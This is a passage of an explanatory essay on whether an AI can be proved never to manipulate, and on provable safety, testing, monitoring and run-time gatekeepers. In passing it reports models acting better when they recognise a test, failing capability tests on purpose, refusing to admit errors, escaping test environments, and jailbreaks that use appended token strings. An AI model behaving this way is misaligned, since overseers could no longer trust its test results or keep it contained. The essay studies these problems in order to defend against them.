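The proofs about software libraries were about crashes, which a machine can recognise. Nobody has defined manipulation in a way that would let a machine recognise it. Even a single conversation is hard to judge, because whether it was manipulative depends on the definition and on what would have happened otherwise.

### Judging one recorded conversation

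Suppose Nora is about to fly to another city to start a new job. Paul wants her to stay, so he tells her about three recent plane crashes. Everything he says is true, and Nora doesn't board. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a similar case to show that somebody can manipulate by telling the truth. They find that notions of manipulation depend on four things:

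- *Incentives*: whether the speaker gains by changing the listener. For an AI, this means that influencing people increased its reward in training.
- *Intent*: whether the speaker plans the influence, as opposed to causing it by chance.
- *Covertness*: how far the listener is unaware of what the speaker is trying to do.
- *Harm*: whether the influence leaves the listener worse off.

A judge couldn't settle any of these from a transcript of Paul's words alone, and would also have to know why he mentioned the crashes, whether Nora saw through him, and how the new job would have gone. Asking Nora may not help much, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them.

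Philosophers disagree about which of these features matter. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes definitions based on hidden influence, on trickery (getting somebody to adopt a false belief or an unfitting emotion) and on pressure. They give different verdicts on ordinary cases:

| Case | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
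| A teenager nags for a new phone | No | No | Yes |
| A surgeon says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A mother makes her son feel guilty about moving away | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Unclear |
| Paul lists real plane crashes | Yes, if Nora doesn't know why | Yes, if her fear becomes excessive | No |

A definition that covers every non-rational influence would include all four, but it would also include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and that no clear boundary separates it from other kinds of influence.

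The law can use yet another standard. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that frightened Nora out of a flight she could easily rebook would probably not break that rule.

Researchers who need to judge many conversations pick a definition of manipulation and write rules for applying it. *CogManip* (2026) has rules for 15 strategies. One of them, "doubling down", applies when a user points out an error, the model plans in its recorded reasoning not to give way, and it then refuses to admit the problem in its reply. Applying this rule requires a record of the model's reasoning, and nobody has a comparable record for Paul.

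### What would have happened otherwise

Intent and harm both involve a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For intent, the counterfactual is about the speaker, and a 2023 definition by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turns it into a test. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the definition to a small game.

In a two-player game, the first player is usually strong but occasionally weak, and can either defend or retreat. The second player sees this move and decides whether to attack. The first player always defends, even when weak, because the second attacks only those who retreat. To test whether the first player intends to prevent an attack, suppose the second would never attack. The first player would then be content to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy, so preventing the attack was the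 reason for defending.

We can apply the same test to Paul by asking whether he would still have mentioned the crashes if Nora had already decided to stay. If not, he mentioned them to keep her there. That alone isn't deception. As usually defined, deception requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. If Paul wanted Nora to believe that flying is dangerous and knew that it isn't, he deceived her even though everything he said was true.

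The counterfactual for harm is about the listener. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. But "without it" can mean that Paul says nothing, that he gives Nora the full accident statistics, or that she reads about the crashes in a newspaper instead. She might board the plane in one of these cases and not in another.

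Even after choosing a baseline, nobody can observe Nora both with and without the conversation. Experiments compare groups instead. If 51 out of 100 people support a policy after a conversation, compared with 30 out of 100 in a similar group that didn't have it, the conversation raised support by 21 percentage points. But the comparison doesn't show which of the 51 would have supported the policy anyway. The conversation might also have won over 25 people and turned four others against the policy.

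Two large experiments from 2026 measured averages of this kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved people's views on UK policies 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, on a 100-point scale. The AI systems seemed to have an advantage because they supplied more information faster. If the information is accurate, this would count as persuasion rather than manipulation under most definitions.

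Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This raised support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. That average includes the 40% of the group who never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation raised support by 21 points.

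These results show why a change in belief is a poor test for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures its effect by how far beliefs shift. The eight weeks of covert argument clearly fit that definition, but the open conversation shifted beliefs far more.

### Measuring influence as information

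Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more mathematical approach in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch divides the world into a living system's inside V, its actions A, its perceptions P and the environment E. Influence normally travels from the environment through the perceptions to the inside. *Infiltration* is influence that skips the perceptions, and at each step it equals

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

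where V′ and A′ are the inside and the actions one moment later. I is *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing E improves a prediction of V′ and A′ for somebody who already knows V, A and P.

Suppose Paul flips a coin, and an implant in Nora's brain makes her want to stay if the coin lands heads and go if it lands tails. Nora sees and hears the same things either way, so her perceptions don't help predict which she will want. The coin determines it, so the infiltration is one bit. If Paul instead tells her about plane crashes when the coin lands heads, the infiltration is zero, because once you know what Nora heard, the coin doesn't help predict what she will want.

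Lies, guilt trips and nagging are a serious problem for defining manipulation as infiltration of a mental boundary, because they all reach the listener through the ears. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that people whose mental boundary stays intact aren't manipulated. A detailed reply to the post accepts that ordinary speech doesn't break the boundary, and calls advertising a weak point of the concept. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* likewise objects that knowing an attacker can use only the normal channels doesn't help much.

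Abram Demski raised a different objection, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know their values, learning about one side gives us no more information about the other. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the objection with a grasshopper that may jump left or right. If each variable describes a fixed region of space and time, no fixed set of variables describes the whole grasshopper and nothing else, because the right set depends on which way it jumps.

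Demski later added a note to *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that variables must describe fixed places. A variable can be "the temperature of the skin", wherever the skin is. Demski still doubts that variables chosen so freely will preserve cause and effect, which Critch needs to tell perceptions from actions. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* also warns against confusing a tool for making inferences with a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

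Another commenter on the membranes post argued that any precise definition of a boundary will either leave easy ways to hurt people without crossing it or be so broad that people cross each other's boundaries all the time. Somebody replied that nobody has proved this for every possible definition. Both seem right, but Critch's definition already has the first problem, because ordinary speech can hurt people without crossing a boundary as he defines it.

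### Writing out "never"

Set the problem of definition aside for a moment, and let M(ℓ, t, k, h, s) mean that Paul manipulates listener ℓ when they talk about topic t, with k at stake, after history h, while Paul is in state s. The claim that Paul never manipulates anyone is then

∀ℓ ∀t ∀k ∀h ∀s ¬M(ℓ, t, k, h, s).

The history covers everything that has passed between the two of them. The state covers everything about Paul at the time, including moods, debts and illnesses he doesn't have yet. For a chatbot, the state includes its parameters, its hidden instructions and any memory or tools its developer adds later.

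Even a crude list of possibilities is too long to sample. With 50 kinds of listener, 100 topics, 10 levels of stake, 20 kinds of history and 10 states, there are 10 million combinations, so 10,000 observed conversations cover at most 0.1% of them. The sample also tends to leave out the same kinds of case each time:

| "Every ..." | What a sample usually contains | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
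| Listener | Adults who agreed to take part | Children, and people in a crisis |
| Topic | A few chosen subjects | Whatever comes up in private |
| Stake | Small payments and opinions | A house, a marriage, a life |
| History | Minutes or weeks of contact | Years of trust or dependence |
| State | The speaker so far | The speaker after a divorce, or the model after an update |

The persuasion experiments have gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues' main experiment used ten UK policy questions, and half of its conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. Velez and colleagues followed people for much longer, but studied only one policy and only registered voters from three US states.

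Researchers can fill some of the gaps by running larger studies. The gap in stakes is harder to fill because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, causing participants real harm would be unethical. In their study, participants could give up a bonus of about three dollars or pounds. Experiments on people will therefore always provide the least evidence about conversations where manipulation would do the most damage.

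### A spotless record and a great temptation

Suppose Paul has had 10,000 conversations, and in each he could have gained up to £500 by manipulating the listener, but he never manipulated anyone. Now a dying client with no family asks him who should inherit a house worth £2 million.

The simplest model of Paul is that he manipulates whenever the gain exceeds some threshold. His record then shows that the threshold is at least £500. One honest conversation with £500 at stake would have shown the same, so the other 9,999 add no information about the threshold. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to larger stakes, because no conversation in the sample had a stake above £500.

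Real people aren't this mechanical. Someone who was honest about £500 is probably more likely than average to be honest about a house, so their record is some evidence. But we infer this from what we know about other people who faced both kinds of temptation, and an evaluator of a new kind of AI has much less experience of that sort.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem for AI agents that act on an internal model of the world. It proves the exact condition under which an agent's known behaviour makes its choice at least partly predictable after a given change in circumstances. If the condition fails, more observations in the old circumstances won't help.

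Suppose Paul behaves well only when he thinks somebody is watching, as some AI models seem to when they recognise a test. His employer could record one conversation in ten without telling him which. If getting caught would cost him £100,000, manipulating somebody would cost him £10,000 on average. If Paul cares only about money, he will stay honest whenever he would gain less than £10,000 from manipulation.

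That result holds for every listener, topic and history, so it is a universal claim. It doesn't require Paul to be a good person, but it assumes that he calculates correctly, that the recordings continue and that reviewers can recognise manipulation. It also doesn't cover the house, even if the employer records everything, because £2 million is far more than the £100,000 he stands to lose.

### A speaker who can send only digits

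We can also avoid relying on Paul's character by limiting what he can send. If he is in a sealed room and can send Nora only digits, he can't shout, cry or flatter her in a warm voice, whoever he is and whatever he wants. This proof depends on the channel, much as the earlier proof about the drug dose depended on the last line of the program.

Paul can still mislead Nora with digits. He can send a false number, or choose between two true ones, as the surgeon does with 90% survival and 10% mortality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate. Nora can remove that choice by asking for the percentage who die, but Paul can still lie about it.

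He may also get language back. If 01 stands for A and 26 for Z, then 10 21 13 16 spells "jump". Nora only has to know or guess the code.

Even a single yes or no, the smallest useful message, can mislead. Paul can lie by answering "no" when Nora asks whether a safe plane is safe. If she asks whether any planes have crashed this year, a true "yes" may frighten her as much as the full stories would. Paul can also convey information through the timing of his answer. If he can choose any of 60 seconds, the timing carries up to 5.9 more bits. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to encode a letter, so 500 can spell out a message of 100 letters.

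A narrow channel makes a different proof possible. Suppose Nora decides in advance what she will do after a "yes" and after a "no", and checks that she can accept both actions. Then no sender, however clever or malicious, can use that one answer to get her to do anything else. Checking two cases covers every possible sender. With 20 yes-or-no answers, she would have to check 2²⁰, or about a million, cases.

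This proof limits what Nora does, assuming that she keeps to her plan and that nothing else gets through. It therefore protects her from bad outcomes, but it doesn't prove that Paul will never lie to her or otherwise manipulate her.

AI safety researchers have considered confining an AI in this way, which they call *boxing*. The detailed reply to the membranes post goes further and suggests forbidding superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Other AIs, no more capable than humans, would reject any action that looked like a message. This would prevent most manipulation, but also everything people now use chatbots for.

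### What evaluators can do with a model but not with a person

A developer can copy a model's parameters, inspect them and run the model again on exactly the same input, but nobody can do any of this with Paul. This difference affects how much an evaluator can find out about each.

Rerunning a conversation makes the test for intent practical. If a chatbot has told Nora about plane crashes, an evaluator can change one earlier message so that she has already decided to stay, and see whether the chatbot still mentions the crashes. The evaluator can't rerun Paul's conversation and can only ask him what he would have said. The persuasion researchers also reran conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues let debaters pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have said there. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' real conversations to measure how often the model would bring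 up basic income.

Rerunning the model can show an evaluator what it would have said to Nora in other circumstances, but not what she would have done if it had said something else. A simulated listener can stand in for her, but then somebody also has to check the assumption that it reacts as she would.

Inspecting the parameters is difficult for another reason besides the size of current models. Carroll and colleagues note that a model may represent the world in terms quite unlike ours. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone, even if it results in influence.

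Paul changes every day, but a developer can keep a model's parameters fixed. A proof about every later state of the model then doesn't have to cover changes to its parameters, though it still has to cover changes to its instructions, memory and tools. If somebody proved a property of the fixed model in all the settings it will run in, the proof would apply to every copy, whereas a proof about Paul would apply only to him.

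Copying also makes the universal claim matter more. A sociable person who has 50 conversations a day for 80 years has about 1.5 million. If that person manipulates in one conversation out of a million, they do so once or twice in a lifetime, and most of us would call them honest without wanting a proof. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has a lifetime's worth in about 21 minutes.

### The missing definition

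The formula for "never" looks like the safety claims about programs, but a single case of those claims can be checked by running the program for a given number of steps, and M can't be checked that way. By most of the definitions above, whether M holds depends on what the speaker intended, what the listener understood and what would have happened otherwise.

A list of forbidden sentences wouldn't be enough. Paul's account of the three crashes would be an honest answer if Nora were a journalist who had asked about recent accidents. So someone with a recording of the words and unlimited time to study it may still be unable to tell whether manipulation took place. Checking the earlier rule that a program must not leak a password also took more than one run, but the second run was easy to produce.

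Suppose a developer trains a classifier C to recognise manipulative replies and blocks every reply that C flags. The developer can then easily prove that no flagged reply reaches a user, provided that every reply goes through the filter. This claim is precise and universal, but it is about what C flags rather than manipulation itself. As with the specifications for sorting, somebody still has to judge how well C matches what people mean by manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

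The claim that a person or an AI "never manipulates" is not yet precise enough to prove, because some of what anything capable of conversation could say will be manipulative by one definition and not by another. A vague word doesn't rule out every universal claim, since a stone never manipulates anyone by any plausible definition.

Some philosophers and lawyers think a complete definition is unnecessary for practical purposes. Cass Sunstein, for example, proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough to pick out the ones governments should regulate. The same approach could work for specifications. "The chatbot never states a deadline that isn't in the company's database" is precise enough to check. It rules out one common kind of false urgency, though it would still allow Paul's stories about the plane crashes.

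## What can be claimed about the safety of an AI system

Some researchers want to prove much broader claims than "the system never states a deadline that isn't in the database", including that an AI much more capable than people cannot cause a catastrophe. Critics think such proofs are infeasible, and developers currently rely mostly on tests to argue that their models are safe.

### The case for guaranteed safety

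In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI that can outthink people. However intelligent a system is, it can't do what is provably impossible, and it can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. Checking is also simple, and the checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore use work from an AI they don't trust, provided the work comes with a proof.

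Their plan has three stages:

1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, for example by training neural networks.
2. AI rewrites these as ordinary code that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed such *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s.
3. Under a global industry standard, powerful chips and operating systems refuse to run any code without a valid proof.

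The programs that people finally use would mostly not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro also think that if a system has no proof of safety, hostile AIs will very likely find a weakness in it. This doesn't follow logically, because a safe system may have no known proof. But nobody could be confident that such a system was safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro want that confidence.

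In 2023 they expected the plan to become feasible soon, because AI would get much better at proving theorems and researchers would learn to extract readable algorithms from neural networks. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, as Claude's 180 million lines of proof show, but nobody has turned a frontier language model into code that a person could follow or a verifier could check.

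David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- *A world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

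A water tank example shows how the parts fit together. The tank holds 100 units, and an AI decides each hour whether to open a valve that drains 8 units an hour. In the world model, rain adds at most 5 units an hour. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A *gatekeeper*, a small program between the AI and the valve, opens the valve whenever the tank holds more than 95 units at the start of an hour, whatever the AI decides.

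"The level is at most 100" is then an invariant. If the level is 95 or less, an hour of rain can raise it to at most 100. If the level is above 95, the open valve drains more than the rain adds. So the tank never overflows, and as with the limit on the drug dose, the proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

### Where the difficulty goes

If a storm brings 9 units of rain an hour, the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection to the whole scheme in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who presents a proof must still convince people that the system is safe, now by showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

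Moving the problem from the AI's weights to the world model can be worthwhile. An expert on rainfall can check the figure of 5 units an hour without knowing anything about AI, but could not check the AI's weights. Verifiers cannot handle the weights of frontier models either, as an earlier section explained, so a scheme that avoids verifying those weights has an advantage. How much the move helps depends on whether people can check the world model.

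*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the scheme with the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges. Engineers calculate forces and tolerances accurately enough to build from the results, but nobody treats those results as a guarantee about the finished structure. The Millennium Bridge in London closed two days after it opened in 2000 because pedestrians' sideways steps made it sway. The design standards of the time didn't cover that force.

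Dickson doubts that AI safety can do better than structural engineering. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a verifier to use, so the best available guarantees would apply to rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Omohundro has replied that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models for its own materials. Critics answered that nobody derives something like the freezing of water from the basic laws without also observing real water. The approximations that work for optical fibres also differ from those that work for friction.

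The critics have the stronger argument. Complete laws don't necessarily have predictable consequences. Software is the clearest example, because a program's code is a complete set of rules for what it will do, but earlier sections gave many programs whose behaviour nobody can predict from the code.

Omohundro's other reply is stronger. He argues that engineers can design systems, such as the tank's gatekeeper, so that proofs about them are easy, and nobody then has to verify the world as it is. But this helps only with the parts of the world that engineers design, and an AI's actions also affect the rest. A commenter in the same debate asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would need a model of every other system the program might reach.

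### DNA synthesis as a test case

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and then pays a laboratory to make its DNA. In their proposal, provably safe infrastructure would stop the attack at every stage. The design software would release only designs that were provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

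Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what some human DNA does, and a proof about a new molecule would also need quantum chemistry far more advanced than today's.

The objection is right about "safe for humans", but there are narrower things to prove about a synthesis machine:

| Claim about the machine | What a proof needs |
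|---|---|
| It makes only orders that an approved screening body has signed | A model of the machine's software and of the signature scheme |
| It never makes a sequence that matches a listed pathogen | The same, plus the list and an exact definition of a match |
| It never makes DNA that is dangerous to people | The same, plus a definition of danger and a model of what any DNA could do in any human body |

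The claim about signatures is much like the properties that AI agents proved for Signal. The claim about matches is also provable, but its value depends on how a match is defined. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can be spelled several ways in DNA. With three spellings each, a protein of 100 amino acids would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible DNA sequences, so a machine that looks for only one of them is easy to evade. Translating each order into a protein before comparing it catches the alternative spellings, but can miss a different protein that does the same harm. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them.

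Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed narrower goals to pursue before anyone tries to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". They suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and securing blockchains, private communications and critical infrastructure. Their *provable contracts*, which control what a physical device may do, can check a cryptographic signature instead of a proof about biology.

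So the objection defeats the broadest version of the proposal but leaves a useful one. A machine that provably makes only signed orders can't be hacked into making unsigned ones. The people who sign the orders still have to decide whether each one is dangerous, and they rely on databases, tests and judgement. The proof also doesn't cover machines built without the restriction, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want the standards to be global.

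### What became of the programmes

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, built a programme called Safeguarded AI around these ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

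In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. ARIA also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Later applications might include balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials.

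Neither change came from a discovery that the mathematics fails. But the programme is probably starting with cybersecurity partly because a large part of the world model there is a processor, whose behaviour is documented in a manual. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025), a late-year issue of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, describes its writer's similar move towards AI security.

Specialists were divided about the more ambitious version even before this. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 of them to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, then ranked the areas by the product of the two ratings. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Practical evaluation and monitoring generally ranked above theoretical work. The respondents disagreed most about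 building AI with verifiable architectures. They gave these ratings before the many AI-written proofs of 2026, which have made some of this work more tractable but haven't produced any world models.

### What testing supports at present

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim in October 2026.

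METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to align the models. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

An argument from limited capability is easier to test than an argument from good intentions. A catastrophe would take many difficult steps, and a model that can't do an essential one can't complete the plan, whatever its intentions. But "the model cannot do this" is still a universal claim, and testers support it by trying and failing to make the model do it. A better prompt might succeed, and a model could fail on purpose. Each stronger model also needs a new argument.

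METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which greatly affects how strong its agreement is as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a review passes all 80 safe models and half of the dangerous ones. Of the 90 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 11%. If the review caught 19 of the 20 dangerous models, only one of the 81 passing models would be dangerous. A reader who sees only that a model passed can't tell which kind of review it passed.

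After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from publication, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims more generally for still relying on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

More than 100 experts from 13 countries, including researchers from leading AI developers and government institutes, reached similar conclusions about the methods when they met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. According to their consensus report, current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on how bad a model's behaviour can get, and established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about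 the worst case. Formal and quantitative methods can't yet provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems either.

The same report cites a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. The claim that no user could get those systems to break their rules was therefore false, not just unproven. Developers have made such attacks take much more effort, and they can support that claim with tests.

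### Guarantees from random noise

Some methods show more than a list of passed tests does, but prove nothing about the whole model. One such method for classifiers is *randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. To smooth an image classifier, one makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label.

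The noise for each colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy "dog", and let the size of a change to the image be the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. The argument has three steps:

1. The noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly changed image overlap heavily, so the classifier can't treat the two groups very differently.
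2. More exactly, if the change has size d, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the changed image's noisy copies get the label "dog", whatever the classifier is like inside.
3. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so "dog" remains the most common label for every such change.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, no change smaller than about 1.16 can alter the label, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 could, at worst, lower the share of "dog" labels from 99% to 91%.

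This is a universal claim about infinitely many changed images, and the proof works for a network of any size because it doesn't depend on the network's internals. However, p has to be estimated by testing on samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Using the smoothed classifier in practice also takes many runs per image.

The guarantee covers only small changes to an input. For 49% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label against all changes smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean distance. Changing each of an image's 150,528 colour values by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale is enough to reach that limit. *Science of Safe AI* calls such threat models narrow and artificial, since real changes to a scene come from rain, fog or tampering.

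Words can't be changed by small amounts in the same sense, but a related method works against one kind of attack on chatbots. An attacker can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of odd tokens to the end. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called *erase-and-check*. To cover endings of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and again with the last 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens erased. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

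The defence runs a filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by erasing between 1 and 20 tokens from its end. If the filter detects a harmful request on its own, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't hide it, because one of the versions checked is the original request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ endings of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter per prompt are enough to guard against all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request that the filter fails to detect. A harmless prompt also goes through the filter 21 times, and any of those runs could wrongly flag it.

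Some researchers are more optimistic about what formal methods can do for large models. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presents frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. The speaker claims that these frameworks give stronger guarantees about new cases than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

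The coverage of such a certificate depends on the set of conversations. A 2025 framework called C³LLM links related questions in a graph, generates conversations as random paths through it, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model in the study, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70%. This is a good way to show that a model is dangerous. When the estimated probability is low, the result has the same form as the 3/n bound and applies to conversations generated as random paths through that graph.

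### Arguments that are allowed to be wrong

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, hopes to reason about a network's internal workings without doing all the work a proof requires. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu explained the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. New information can overturn such an argument, but not a valid proof.

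One example is the program that opens the safe if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Near two million, about one number in 14.5 is prime, and an even number of that size can be split into two parts in about a million ways. If the parts were prime independently of each other, about one split in 210 would consist of two primes, or some 4,750 splits in all. The chance of there being none, which would make the number an exception, would be less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, and it shrinks further for larger numbers. By this argument, the program will almost certainly never open the safe, although nobody has proved it.

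The same reasoning gives a similar figure for the odd number 2,000,005, but that figure is badly wrong. When two numbers add up to an odd number, one of them is even, and the only even prime is 2, so at most one split can work. Once somebody points this out, the argument has to take it into account, and the estimate falls to at most one.

For an AI model, a heuristic argument might estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. It could assume that the small irregularities in a network mostly cancel, whereas the proofs about tiny transformers had to allow for the worst case. But a hidden trigger, planted or accidental, may be the kind of connection that the argument leaves out.

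There is little evidence so far that this works for language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs on transformers with up to four layers. The outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce such an output even once. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling. A refined form of testing, which searched for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrected for that search, did better still.

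### Checking each output

A gatekeeper can also check a model's outputs. Suppose a large model sorts lists, and a short program checks each result against the specification from the earlier section. The program delivers the result if it passes and an error message if it fails. A proof about the short program alone then shows that, for every possible list, the user gets either a correctly sorted list or an error.

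The proof does not show how often the user gets an error. A model that always returns nonsense would also satisfy the claim, so someone still has to test whether the system is useful.

Checking individual outputs works well when a machine can judge each one separately, but agents take many steps, and harm can come from the combination. A rule that blocks transfers above £100 doesn't stop an agent from emptying an account in 50 transfers of £90. If somebody thinks of tracking the total, a checker can keep a running total and enforce a daily limit, which makes "the total is at most the limit" an invariant.

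*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way of applying formal methods to AI agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a short series of steps. In one of the studies, on agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. This might happen if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks it from booking a new one, which leaves the customer without a flight even though every completed action was permitted.

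For vaguer properties, such as whether a medical answer is right, a monitor usually has nothing to check the answer against when it appears. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth as the main limit on run-time monitoring. Developers then use another model as the judge, and only tests can show how often that model is wrong, as with the filter for manipulative replies.

Operators also need to maintain monitors. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on reasoning like that in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor AI systems and update their defences.

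### Proofs about the software around a model

A frontier model runs inside a lot of ordinary software, which stores its weights, passes on its requests and isolates it from other computers. Proofs about that software are feasible now, and AI agents have already escaped test environments through faults in it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that developers can use proofs to remove whole classes of vulnerability instead of patching them one by one, and that proofs can secure a substantial part, though not all, of the vulnerable components.

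RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes one possible design built around this idea. To keep a model's weights and its users' data secret and unaltered, the design divides a data centre into strictly separated parts, connects some of them with data diodes (hardware that lets data pass in one direction only), and uses formally verified protocols where information has to cross. RAND considers the design feasible with existing technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

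Such proofs would support the claim that data leaves the building only through the listed channels. They wouldn't restrict what the model sends through a channel that is meant to be open. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* compares the security of the whole system to Swiss cheese, because it still has holes even if one module has none.

### How aviation combines tests and proofs

Aviation already has rules for replacing tests with proofs. DO-178C is the standard for software on airliners, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal methods to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing. They have to justify that the method is sound and state the assumptions behind each analysis. Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced some tests of small program units with proofs for software on the A380.

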